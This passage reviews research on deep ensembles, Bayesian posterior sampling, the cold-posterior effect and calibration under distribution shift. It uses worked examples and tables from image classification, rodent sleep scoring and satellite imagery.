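The benefit is large on data similar to the training set. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10 with three ways of averaging. The table shows the mean results of five runs on ordinary test photographs.

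| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | none |
| Dropout during prediction | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| BatchEnsemble (shared weights) | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.037 |

The last column is the mutual information from the two-coin example. The deep ensemble reduced log loss by about a third and ECE by about four fifths. Temperature scaling might have given the single network a similar ECE, but it could not have raised its accuracy.

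### Why separately trained networks differ

Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, attribute the variety among ensemble members to the shape of the training loss. Training moves the weights downhill, and different starting points usually lead to different basins, which are separate regions of good solutions. Networks from different basins tend to disagree more on new inputs than networks from the same basin. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, note that most of the variety comes from the random starting weights, and less from the random order of the training examples. Training each member on a different sample of the data often makes the ensemble worse, because networks that see fewer examples are weaker.

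Variety lowers the loss in a way that can be calculated exactly. If $M$ networks give the true label probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with average $\bar p$, the ensemble's log loss is

$$-\log \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(-\log p_m) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{\bar p}{p_m}.$$

The first sum is the members' average loss. The second, called the ambiguity, is never negative, and it is zero when all members give the true label the same probability. An ensemble's log loss is therefore never higher than its members' average, though it can be higher than its best member's. For example, if two networks give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their losses are 0.105 and 1.204, which average 0.655. The ensemble gives it a probability of 0.6 and has a loss of 0.511, so the ambiguity is 0.144.

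BatchEnsemble shows what happens without variety. Wen and colleagues designed it in 2020 to give the benefits of an ensemble at almost the cost of one network. Each layer has one full table of weights $W$, and each member $i$ adds only two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's own weights are

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top,$$

which means that the weight in row $a$ and column $b$ is multiplied by the $a$-th number in $r_i$ and the $b$-th number in $s_i$. For a layer with 512 rows and 512 columns, four members need 262,144 shared weights and 4,096 extra numbers, while four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights.

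In the table, BatchEnsemble's scores are close to the single network's, and its members hardly disagree. To find out why, Zamyatin and colleagues trained four-member ensembles of a small network on handwritten digits. Two BatchEnsemble members almost always gave an image the same label, even when the image was unfamiliar, and their weights were nearly identical. The deep ensemble's members had very different weights and disagreed often. Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings available to separate networks. This restriction alone would not make the members alike, since negative numbers in $r_i$ could flip the signs of whole rows of weights, but training did not produce such differences.

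Wen and colleagues had reported better results for BatchEnsemble, but they used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data, compared with 75 in the later study. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of the original gain to the larger networks but have not tested the method at that size.

### When averaging makes predictions underconfident

Averaging does not always improve calibration. Wu and Gales showed in 2021 that an ensemble of well-calibrated networks can be underconfident, and Rahaman and Thiéry found the same year that deep ensembles are not necessarily better calibrated than their members.

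Suppose two networks classify photographs as cats or dogs. One has learned to look only at the ears and the other only at the tail. Each clue points to the right animal in 80% of photographs, independently of the other, and each network assigns a probability of 0.8 to the animal its clue suggests, so both are perfectly calibrated. They agree on 68% of the photographs, where the ensemble's confidence is 0.8 but the shared answer is right 94% of the time. They disagree on the other 32%, and there the ensemble correctly outputs 0.5.

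The ensemble's ECE is 0.10, while each member's is 0. But the ensemble has a lower log loss, 0.429 instead of 0.500, because it separates the easy photographs from the hard ones. Dividing the logit of the averaged probability by a temperature of 0.5 raises 0.8 to 0.94 and lowers the log loss to 0.374.

The same thing can happen with any number of networks and labels. The highest probability in an average prediction cannot exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities, so an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. If the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, its confidence must be too low. If the members are overconfident, as trained networks often are, the same drop in confidence corrects their overconfidence. This probably explains much of the improvement in ECE in Zamyatin and colleagues' table.

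The remedy is to recalibrate the ensemble as a whole. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared tuning each network separately with tuning for the ensemble's loss, on image, graph, table and text data. Joint tuning generally did as well or better, with clear benefits for temperature scaling and for deciding when to stop training. It made little difference whether they applied a shared temperature to each member's logits or, as Rahaman and Thiéry had proposed, to the averaged probabilities. The drawback of joint tuning is that all the members must leave the same examples out of their training, so Fredsgaard and Schmidt suggest a compromise in which the held-out sets overlap only partly.

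A larger comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), supports ensembles more generally. It covered 420 models trained on eight tasks, with images that included wildlife photographs, mammograms and chest X-rays. Ensembles improved calibration with every correction method tested. The evidence that ensembles usually help is fairly strong, but anyone averaging networks that are already recalibrated should check for underconfidence.

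### Whether one larger network would do as well

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one network and takes five times as long to train and run. Abe and colleagues have asked whether a single larger network would do just as well. In the example with cats and dogs, it would do better. A network that used both the ears and the tail would output 0.94 when they agree and 0.5 when they don't, which gives the log loss of 0.374 without combining networks. The plain average of the two smaller networks never exceeds 80% confidence.

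Real networks of the same design all see the whole photograph, so the example exaggerates what an ensemble misses. Zamyatin and colleagues cite work by Lobacheva and colleagues from 2020 as evidence that enlarging a network and adding members bring different benefits even when the total number of weights is the same. But they also attribute the gain in the early BatchEnsemble results mostly to larger networks, which fits Abe and colleagues' doubt. Comparing an ensemble with a single member cannot separate the effect of adding members from the effect of adding weights, because the ensemble always has more weights. A larger single network also cannot provide the information in the members' disagreement.

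### The cold-posterior effect

Sampling faced a more serious objection in 2020, when Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that predictions from a sampled posterior were worse than those of one ordinary network. They used a refined form of Langevin sampling on two tasks, CIFAR-10 photographs and film reviews from the website IMDB. Predictions improved greatly when they replaced the posterior with a "cold" version,

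$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto e^{-U(w)/T},$$

where $U$ is the training loss plus the penalty from the prior. A temperature $T$ of 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A temperature of 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training example, and the prior, ten times. For example, after three heads in four tosses and a uniform prior, the average estimate for the chance of heads is 0.67. At a temperature of 0.1, the same four tosses count as 30 heads in 40, and the estimate moves to 0.74 with much less uncertainty. This temperature changes which weights the sampler visits, unlike temperature scaling, which changes the logits of a finished network.

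On photographs, temperatures below 0.1 clearly improved accuracy and log loss, and the benefit lasted down to 0.0001. Brier score and ECE also improved. On film reviews, the best temperatures were about 0.01 to 0.2. These results looked bad for Bayesian methods. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampler's random noise disappears and the weights settle at peaks of the posterior. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) point out in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* that the cold posterior then approaches a deep ensemble.

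If Bayes' rule is applied correctly to the right model, counting the data more than once should not help, so Wenzel and colleagues looked for a fault in the sampler, the prior or the likelihood. They tested the sampler on artificial data from small networks, where a temperature of 1 must be best on average. A temperature of 1 was best, and the results agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Changing the batch size on the real tasks did not remove the effect.

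The prior seemed a more likely cause. Before any training, each network drawn from the standard normal prior assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs to just a few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not help, and the cold posterior effect became stronger in deeper and wider networks. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier successes of Bayesian deep learning had relied on temperatures below 1, in one case because of a programming mistake. They doubted that more accurate approximations of the posterior were worth pursuing if the posterior predicted badly.

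### Sampling the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The sampler in those experiments was only approximate on the large networks. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues removed most of the doubt this left by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full training set, using 512 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks). On CIFAR-10, each draw took about an hour. They ran three chains of 290 draws each, which took about 61 million passes through the training data, and discarded the first 50 draws of each chain. Their comparison ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000 passes.

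At a temperature of 1, the sampled networks had better accuracy and log loss than both a single network and the ensemble of 50 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and film reviews, but they did not have a clear advantage in calibration. The single network had the worst ECE on every dataset, and the other methods were roughly equal. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble was among the best calibrated, and the sampled networks were somewhat underconfident.

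These results show that the ordinary posterior can predict well, but the conditions favored it. Izmailov and colleagues used no data augmentation because it has no simple Bayesian interpretation. Without augmentation, their single network was only 83.4% accurate on CIFAR-10, and their sampled networks were 89.6% accurate. Wenzel and colleagues trained an ordinary network of nearly the same design with augmentation, and it reached 92.2%. Izmailov and colleagues' sampled networks also lost their advantage on corrupted photographs.

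Izmailov and colleagues then ran Wenzel and colleagues' code with and without data augmentation. The table shows accuracy and log loss on CIFAR-10 for the version of the network that Wenzel and colleagues used.

| Training images | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 87.5%, log loss 0.376 | 91.1%, log loss 0.282 |
| Without augmentation | 86.9%, log loss 0.401 | 85.2%, log loss 0.479 |

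Cooling helped only when the images were augmented. A second version of the network, which normalized signals between layers differently, showed the same pattern. But the best result in the table comes from a cold posterior with augmentation, so leaving augmentation out is a poor solution in practice.

### Why augmentation favors a cold posterior

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) worked out the cause in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*. Each step uses one altered version of a photograph, but the formula still counts the photograph as one observation. Over many steps, a photograph with ten versions contributes the average of ten log probabilities, so each version counts as only a tenth of an observation.

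Suppose one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on all ten versions of a photograph, and another gives it 0.5. If each version counted fully, the first network's likelihood would be $1.8^{10}$, or about 357, times the second's. With the usual formula the factor is only 1.8, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 357. Ten versions of one photograph carry less information than ten different photographs, so the right factor is probably between 1.8 and 357.

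Another cause is that the standard likelihood has no term for how reliable the labels are. If every list of class probabilities is equally plausible beforehand, one observed label raises the expected probability of that class to only $2/(C+1)$, where $C$ is the number of classes. This is 18% for ten classes and 2% for a hundred, which is too low for a photograph of a cat that a second person would nearly always label the same way. Adlam, Snoek and Smith had already argued in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2020) that common priors greatly overestimate the noise in such labels, and that cooling often reflects what people believe about them. Kapoor and colleagues caution that the prior over weights changes the exact percentages in a real network.

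They then built the reliability of the labels into the model, which matched or exceeded the results of cooling at a temperature of 1 with augmentation. Marek and colleagues found that the approximation also changed the likelihood so that it no longer gives a valid distribution over classes. They replaced it with a prior that favors confident predictions, with a limit on how strongly it can do so, and this nearly matched the cold posterior. Widening the normal prior did not work, because it makes networks confident before training but not after.

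Augmentation may not be the whole explanation. Marek and colleagues cite Nabarro and colleagues, who gave augmented images a proper likelihood and still found that cooling helped, and Noci and colleagues, who found a stronger effect on smaller datasets. Marek and colleagues conclude that there are several causes, all of which make the network fit its training data too loosely. The cold-posterior effect is therefore weak evidence against averaging over weights, and better evidence that the usual likelihood describes carefully labeled photographs poorly. Anyone who samples a posterior for such data has to correct for this.

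### Whether an ensemble is already Bayesian

If a cold posterior approaches a deep ensemble, the ensemble may itself be a rough Bayesian method. Wilson and Izmailov argue that it is, and they object to presenting ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. All Bayesian methods for large networks are approximate, so it is useful to compare how close each one comes to the exact posterior predictive. When there is only enough computation for 10 to 100 sets of weights, Wilson and Izmailov think it is better to choose good solutions from different basins than to draw many similar samples from one.

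They also answer several common objections to calling ensembles Bayesian. Weight decay gives ensembles a prior. Equal weighting is reasonable because separately trained networks reach similar losses. Ensembles do not converge to the posterior as the number of members grows, but neither do the Laplace approximation and most variational methods, which are generally called Bayesian.

Sommer and Rügamer disagree, citing work by Wild and colleagues for the view that a deep ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases. A model with a single best solution shows the problem. In the earlier logistic regression with one weight and four training examples, the posterior has a variance of 0.79, but every member of an ensemble trained with the same prior would end at the same weight, 0.68, so the ensemble would have no spread. Wilson and Izmailov agree that ensembles make little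 sense for such models, but reply that large networks have many separate solutions.

The table compares each method's predictions on CIFAR-10 with those from Izmailov and colleagues' Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples. Agreement is the share of photographs that get the same label from both methods. Total variation is the average amount of probability that would have to move between labels to make the two predictions equal.

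| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Hamiltonian chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Langevin sampling with momentum and a cyclical step size | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Plain Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

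The ensemble was about as close to the reference as plain Langevin sampling and clearly closer than the variational method. Izmailov and colleagues write that it beat two of the Langevin samplers on total variation here, but their figures show it slightly behind both. Part of the agreement comes from accuracy alone, since two accurate methods will agree on most photographs. On this evidence, Wilson and Izmailov are right that "non-Bayesian" is a poor guide to an ensemble's predictions. But similar predictions on familiar photographs do not make an ensemble's spread a posterior, so Sommer and Rügamer's objection about the spread still stands.

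The study also weakens the explanation based on separate basins. With the amount of computation fixed, two or three Hamiltonian chains did only slightly better than one. A single chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated regions, yet it found networks that disagreed usefully. A possible reason, offered by Kobialka and colleagues, is that the posterior becomes less fragmented as a network gets more weights than it needs, because the extra weights create continuous paths between settings that fit the data equally well.

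### The case for sampling in 2026

Sommer and Rügamer use the same point to argue that sampling is ready to replace ensembles. They think exploring the area around each trained network adds more than training further networks. Their clearest example is a small regression task on airfoil data, with a network of three hidden layers of 16 units. One chain with 1,000 samples had a better log predictive density than an ensemble of ten. The ensemble needed 35 members to match the chain, and training them took longer, even in parallel on ten processor cores.

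Sommer and Rügamer also collected results from larger image networks. The log losses in the table are for ordinary test images.

| Task and network | Weights | Ordinary method | Its log loss | Log loss with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | Deep ensemble | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Imagenette, vision transformer | 22 million | Deep ensemble | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, wide convolutional network | 73 million | Weight averaging | 0.56 | 0.31 |

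Accuracy rose from 90% to 91% on the first task. It stayed at 77% on the second, so the gain on that task came from better probabilities. On the third task, a calibration error similar to ECE fell from 0.014 to 0.005.

The largest improvement, from 0.56 to 0.31, is over the weakest baseline, weight averaging. This method takes the mean of the weights from several points in one training run, which produces a single network. The improvement therefore shows that sampling can beat one network with 73 million weights, but not that it can beat an ensemble of such networks. In Zamyatin and colleagues' study, an ordinary ensemble also reduced the log loss of a single network by more than a third.

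The airfoil result and the first two rows of the table come from Sommer and Rügamer's group, and the third row comes from Paulin and colleagues. Both groups tested samplers they had developed, and researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than its rivals. Zamyatin and colleagues, who were not promoting a sampler, used the same type of network as in the first row and got a log loss of 0.152 from an ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-10, much better than the 0.26 that Sommer and Rügamer report for sampling. Zamyatin and colleagues trained their networks differently, so sampling might also improve on their ensemble. But the ensemble in the first row was far from the best that ordinary training can achieve.

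Other independent comparisons are mixed. In the Neural Testbed, Langevin sampling beat a deep ensemble mainly on joint predictions, but the problems were small and artificial. Roschewitz and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Seligmann and colleagues in which ensembles were more effective than any single Bayesian method on changed data. Neither study included the newest samplers, nor did those by Zamyatin, Fredsgaard, Roschewitz and their colleagues. The claim that sampling beats a well-tuned ensemble on large networks therefore depends mainly on results from people who develop samplers.

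Computation also limits the case for sampling. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that sampling from a trained network takes about as long as training it did, compared with 10 to 100 times as long in older methods. Prediction, however, can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with a single network. In the airfoil example, the chain was quicker to produce than the 35 networks that matched it, but it needs 1,000 passes per prediction instead of 35. Sampling may be worthwhile for a scientist who trains a small model and uses it a few hundred times. For a service that answers millions of requests, the ensemble would take much less computation unless someone can compress the samples into a small set without losing their advantage.

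## Whether the gains hold when the data change

Most comparisons of ensembles with sampled posteriors use test photographs from the same source as the training set. In practice, a network must also handle blurred pictures, images from new cameras and data from patients at other hospitals. A covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for any given input stays the same.

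The three positions differ when the data change. In an earlier example, a network produced a logit of 4 for every example and was right on 88% of them, so a temperature of 2.01 corrected its confidence. Suppose a scratched lens lowers its accuracy to 60% while the logits stay at 4. The same temperature still gives a confidence of 0.88, and matching the new accuracy would take a temperature of 9.9. Finding that value requires labeled pictures taken through the scratched lens, and there are none when the scratch first appears.

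In theory, a posterior needs no such labels. All the sampled weights have to fit the training examples, so their predictions agree on similar inputs but can differ elsewhere. Their averaged confidence should therefore fall as the data change. The same should happen in a deep ensemble if its members have learned different rules.

### Distorted photographs

This research starts from a benchmark that Ovadia, Nado and colleagues published in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained classifiers of images, text and online advertising data, then tested the image classifiers on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity.

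On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the methods had similarly low ECE under mild distortion. As the distortion grew stronger, the ECE of the temperature-scaled network rose sharply. It was still much better than the uncorrected network, but ensembles and dropout usually did better. An ensemble of ten had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE under strong distortion. Larger ensembles, of up to 50 networks, helped further, though five networks gave most of the gain.

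Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble did better only because it had more weights. Doubling the number of filters in the single network, which roughly quadruples its weights, did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong distortion. An ensemble of ten has even more weights, but the result is still good evidence that, on changed data, the variety among members matters as well as their total size.

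The ranking of the methods was different on handwritten digits that had been rotated or shifted sideways. Variational inference had the worst accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score on strongly altered ones. Most methods still gave high confidence on images from outside the ten classes.

### Why an accurate posterior can do worse

In the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study, the sampled networks did better than an ordinary network on familiar CIFAR-10 photographs. But on heavily pixelated photographs they were right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary network, an awkward result for the Bayesian position.

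*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every picture and stored as 0. The weights that connect these pixels to the next layer always multiply 0, so they have no effect on the training loss. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior of such a weight is the same as its prior, and every sample contains a random value for it. Ordinary training with weight decay sets the same weight to 0, where the prior is highest. When a test picture has bright corners, they have no effect on the ordinary network's output, but each sampled network multiplies them by random numbers.

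The same problem can occur without pixels that are always black. If two neighboring pixels are equal in every training picture, only the sum of their weights affects the loss. Weights of 2 and 2 give the same result as 3 and 1 when both pixels are 1. If noise changes the pixels to 2 and 0, the first pair still gives 4 but the second gives 6. Weight decay pushes the weights toward 2 and 2, which have the smaller sum of squares, while a sampler visits many pairs. Any linear dependence among the inputs leaves some combination of weights that the training data don't determine, which fits the finding that noise was among the most damaging distortions for the sampled networks.

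In a model with a single layer, random weights with an average of zero only lower the confidence. In a deeper network, the noise also passes through the activation functions, after which it no longer averages to zero. For example, a ReLU unit that normally receives −1 outputs 0. If random weights add noise with a standard deviation of 2, the unit outputs 0.40 on average, and the next layer receives a signal that should not be there.

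Izmailov and colleagues tested small networks on many kinds of changed data. A sampled network with a Laplace prior (which allows more large weights than a normal prior) did no better than guessing on digits with added fog or brightness, while an ensemble of ten trained networks stayed above 90% accuracy. When convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the sampled ones were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than both the ensemble and a single trained network. Sampled networks did best on rotated, stretched and shifted digits. A cold posterior helped against noise but hardly at all on average.

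"Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift" attributes the problem to the prior and proposes one with a small variance in the first-layer directions that the training inputs never use, which made the sampled networks more robust. This diagnosis seems right. The sampled weights did disagree about unfamiliar inputs, as the theory requires, but a standard normal prior treats a corner pixel as no less important than one in the middle, though corner pixels usually matter less. An ensemble avoids the problem because every member trains with weight decay, which shrinks the weights in the unused directions. The experiments leave out data augmentation, and training on images with added noise would probably constrain the weights in many of those directions.

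### Sleeping mice and rats

Artificial distortions are easy to make but may not resemble the changes that networks encounter in use. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested real changes using sleep scoring, in which a person labels every four-second window of electrical signals from an animal's brain and muscles as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained networks to do this on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice.

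The familiar test set was 36 recordings of other mice from the same source. Of the five changed groups, one had 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy. The other four came from outside laboratories and had 22 recordings in total. One of these four contained genetically altered mice and another contained rats. The outside laboratories also recorded a different second brain signal and used their own scorers.

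They tested two networks of about a million weights each. U-Sleep is purely convolutional, and the CNN-GRU adds a recurrent layer that carries information from one window to the next. They compared an ordinary network and its temperature-scaled version with nine methods. Five of these appeared in earlier sections: the last-layer Laplace approximation, SWAG, mean-field variational inference, Langevin sampling and weight averaging (SWA). Variational gradient descent learns a normal distribution for each weight, all with the same fixed width. The other three average ten separately trained networks: a deep ensemble, and ensembles of SWA and SWAG solutions called MultiSWA and MultiSWAG.

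The table shows Brier scores multiplied by 100, where lower is better, and log predictive densities, where higher is better. The figures for changed data are averages over the five groups.

| Method | U-Sleep, familiar: Brier | U-Sleep, changed: Brier | U-Sleep, changed: log density | CNN-GRU, changed: Brier | CNN-GRU, changed: log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 9.4 | 24.2 | −0.481 | 21.5 | −0.423 |
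| Temperature scaling | 9.4 | 23.9 | −0.460 | 21.0 | −0.396 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 9.4 | 24.2 | −0.481 | 21.5 | −0.423 |
| Variational gradient descent | 9.1 | 25.7 | −0.473 | 18.8 | −0.356 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 9.9 | 22.6 | −0.415 | 20.2 | −0.390 |
| SWA | 7.1 | 21.7 | −0.435 | 21.2 | −0.396 |
| SWAG | 6.9 | 19.8 | −0.376 | 19.5 | −0.361 |
| Langevin sampling | 7.2 | 19.4 | −0.362 | 19.7 | −0.375 |
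| Deep ensemble | 7.0 | 16.2 | −0.299 | 18.7 | −0.347 |
| MultiSWA | 6.7 | 16.6 | −0.315 | 20.9 | −0.382 |
| MultiSWAG | 6.6 | 16.5 | −0.311 | 19.3 | −0.352 |

The deep ensemble had the best scores on changed data for both networks. A log predictive density of −0.481 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.62 for the correct label. Temperature scaling raised this to 0.63 and the ensemble to 0.74. MultiSWAG had the best average rank on log predictive density over all the test sets, so sampling around each trained network may help a little. But the plain ensemble did slightly better on average over the changed groups.

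The gains on familiar data were modest in points, as Sørensen and colleagues say, but in proportion they were closer to the gains on changed data. The ensemble reduced U-Sleep's Brier score by 26% on familiar data and by 33% on changed data. The contrast is clearer for SWA, which trains a single network a little longer and averages its weights. On familiar data, SWA matched the ensemble for U-Sleep and beat it for the CNN-GRU, with a Brier score of 6.9 against 7.3, but it was well behind for both on changed data. One well-trained network was therefore enough in this task as long as the recordings came from the same source as the training data.

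Much of the ensemble's gain came from predicting labels more accurately. U-Sleep's accuracy on changed data rose from 84.6% to 89.0%, and its ECE fell from 0.077 to 0.047. The CNN-GRU's accuracy rose from 86.4% to 88.0%, but its ECE changed little, from 0.071 to 0.066. The size of the U-Sleep gain is uncertain. Over five training runs, the ordinary network's Brier score averaged 24.2, with a 95% interval of ±6.7 points, so part of the ensemble's benefit is protection against an unlucky run.

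Langevin sampling improved on the ordinary network in both cases, whereas Hamiltonian sampling, a more accurate method, did not do so on the pixelated photographs. One likely reason is the narrow prior, which limits the damage from weights that the data do not constrain. Its standard deviation was about 0.01 for U-Sleep and 0.017 for the CNN-GRU. The chain also started from a trained network, and Sørensen and colleagues do not claim that it converged.

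### Finding the changed recordings and the doubtful windows

Uncertainty is useful for more than improving probabilities. Sørensen and colleagues also used the entropy of the predictions to look for specific kinds of problems. The scores below use the same scale as the earlier test of DDU, where guessing would give 50.

- **Changed recordings:** The best averaging methods raised the score from 72 to 83 for U-Sleep and from 75 to 85 for the CNN-GRU. Two older sleep-scoring programs reached 86 and 88, although their probabilities on changed data were much worse.
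- **Windows with signal artifacts:** The score rose from 44 to 66 and from 54 to 71.
- **Windows that two human scorers labeled differently:** All methods scored between 71 and 77, with no consistent gain from averaging.

The last result is not surprising, since disagreement between experts is largely aleatoric and adding networks mainly helps measure epistemic uncertainty. To test this, Sørensen and colleagues split the entropy into epistemic and aleatoric parts. The epistemic part was generally worse at finding the disputed windows, and the aleatoric part was not consistently better than the total.

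Averaging did help to decide which windows to pass to a person. With the most uncertain windows passed on first, the error rate on the rest, averaged over every possible share passed on, was 5.4% for the ordinary U-Sleep network and 2.6% for MultiSWAG. For the CNN-GRU, it fell from 5.5% to 3.6% at best.

Several things changed at once in most of the groups, so the study cannot show whether the laboratory, the species or the electrodes caused the most trouble. The groups were also small, and the networks received only rodent data.

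### Scans, wildlife and the order of corrections

Roschewitz and colleagues cover a wider range of real changes, such as new scanners, hospitals and countries. They found that ensembles of only three models helped under every correction method, which agrees with the sleep study. Temperature scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration on changed data, while scaling the averaged prediction usually gave better calibration on familiar data.

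The earlier example of two networks that look at a pet's ears and tail suggests why. Scaling the average raised the confidence in their shared answers from 0.80 to 0.94, which matched their accuracy on familiar photographs. If the photographs change and the accuracy of the shared answers falls to 85%, the original 0.80 is 0.05 too low and the scaled 0.94 is 0.09 too high. An average that is underconfident on familiar data can lose some accuracy before it becomes overconfident.

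The same study also found that single networks were best calibrated on changed data when the temperature was fitted on familiar images plus a small number of unrelated ones, in this case photographs of textures. This worked even for medical scans, which look nothing like textures. With the unrelated images added, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for changed data. Networks fine-tuned from a large pretrained model were also much better calibrated than networks trained from scratch.

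These gains often came with worse calibration on familiar data, and the texture images often harmed ensembles. Lowering confidence everywhere improves calibration when accuracy has dropped but worsens it otherwise. Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the temperature to each image's distance from the training data, which should avoid this trade-off. It helped on some tasks, harmed others and made little difference on many.

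### Far outside the data

Changed scans and recordings still resemble the training data to some extent. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, studied points much farther from the training data, using artificial data whose true probabilities they could calculate. Each point has two features, and its chance of belonging to class 2 depends only on its distance $r$ from the center. In their first dataset, fewer than 1% of the points lie beyond a distance of 40. They tested the methods on such points and on others at distances of 700 to 1,000.

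They compared four neural methods (an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, dropout and evidential deep learning) with two non-neural ones. These were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models how the points of each class are spread. All six were well calibrated where training points were plentiful. Far from the training points, the neural methods gave class 2 a probability of about 1, with an uncertainty of about 0. Evidential deep learning was somewhat less extreme on the first dataset, with noisy estimates around 0.9. The Gaussian process stayed near 0.5 with high uncertainty.

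The formulas that generated the data show how much this confidence was worth. In the first dataset, the odds of class 2 against class 1 are

$$\frac{25}{87{,}480}\, r^4 e^{-2r/15}.$$

The probability of class 2 is 0.81 at a distance of 30, 0.04 at 100 and practically 0 at 700, so the networks were almost certain of the wrong class. In the second dataset the odds are $r^2/54$, and the networks were right to be almost certain at 700. Nothing in the training points distinguishes the two cases at that distance, so the Gaussian process's 0.5 was the reasonable answer in both.

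The ensemble's failure is more worrying than the single network's because disagreement among its members was supposed to prevent it. Over most of the range of the training data, class 2 becomes more common with distance. Every member learns this trend and, being a ReLU network, extends it without limit, so the members agree despite starting from different random weights. Grefsrud and colleagues found settings that gave less extreme answers far away, but those networks also fit the training data poorly. The problem has only two features, and distances of 700 are extreme, so the result shows a limit of ensembles but doesn't contradict their gains on moderately changed data.

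### Why treating only the last layer can fail

Last-layer methods avoid the dead-pixel problem because the earlier layers keep their trained weights. But in the sleep study, the last-layer Laplace approximation had the same average accuracy, Brier score, log predictive density and ECE as the ordinary network, to every reported digit, on both familiar and changed data.

The narrow prior probably explains most of this. A Laplace posterior is never wider than its prior, which for U-Sleep had a standard deviation of about 0.01 per weight. If an input's feature vector has Euclidean length 10, the standard deviation of its logit is then at most 0.1, and averaging moves a logit of 4 to 3.99. More than three million labeled windows narrow the posterior further. Kristiadi and colleagues had obtained large effects with the same method by choosing a prior width that gave low confidence on noise images.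 The sleep study is therefore a fair test of the method with a prior tuned for accuracy, but it doesn't show how well the method could do with a better prior.

All the sampled last layers share the same features, a more basic limit that a wider prior would not remove. If the earlier layers turn a cloudy picture of a forest into nearly the same features as a clear picture of a lake, every sampled last layer will label the forest a lake about as confidently as it labels the real lake.

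This can be a serious problem with satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into features, by training only a small final layer on top of each. Eight encoders had been trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was a random baseline. The tests added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels.

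At the third level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and almost every model became overconfident. The satellite encoders' average ECE rose from 0.034 on clear images to 0.400 under this cloud. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not reduce ECE under this cloud. It went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for encoders trained on ordinary photographs.

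Two other remedies also changed only the final layer. Averaging five separately trained final layers changed the ECE at the same level of cloud by between −0.093 and +0.007, depending on the encoder. Lehmann and colleagues call this a deep ensemble, but its members share all their features, unlike the ensembles in the sleep study. A Gaussian process as the final layer roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108, probably because it lowered confidence on all images rather than only on cloudy ones.

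Lehmann and colleagues then measured how much the features changed when they corrupted the images. On a scale where 1 means that the images keep the same arrangement relative to each other, the satellite encoders averaged 0.82 and the others 0.61. In all 15 combinations of corruption and level, encoders whose features changed less tended to have a larger rise in ECE, though only six of the correlations were statistically significant. The satellite encoders lost just as much accuracy as the others, so their stable features had stopped carrying the information that the final layer needed. One encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident, so stability alone does not cause overconfidence. The two groups of encoders also differ in design and size, and Lehmann and colleagues present the link between stable features and overconfidence as a hypothesis.

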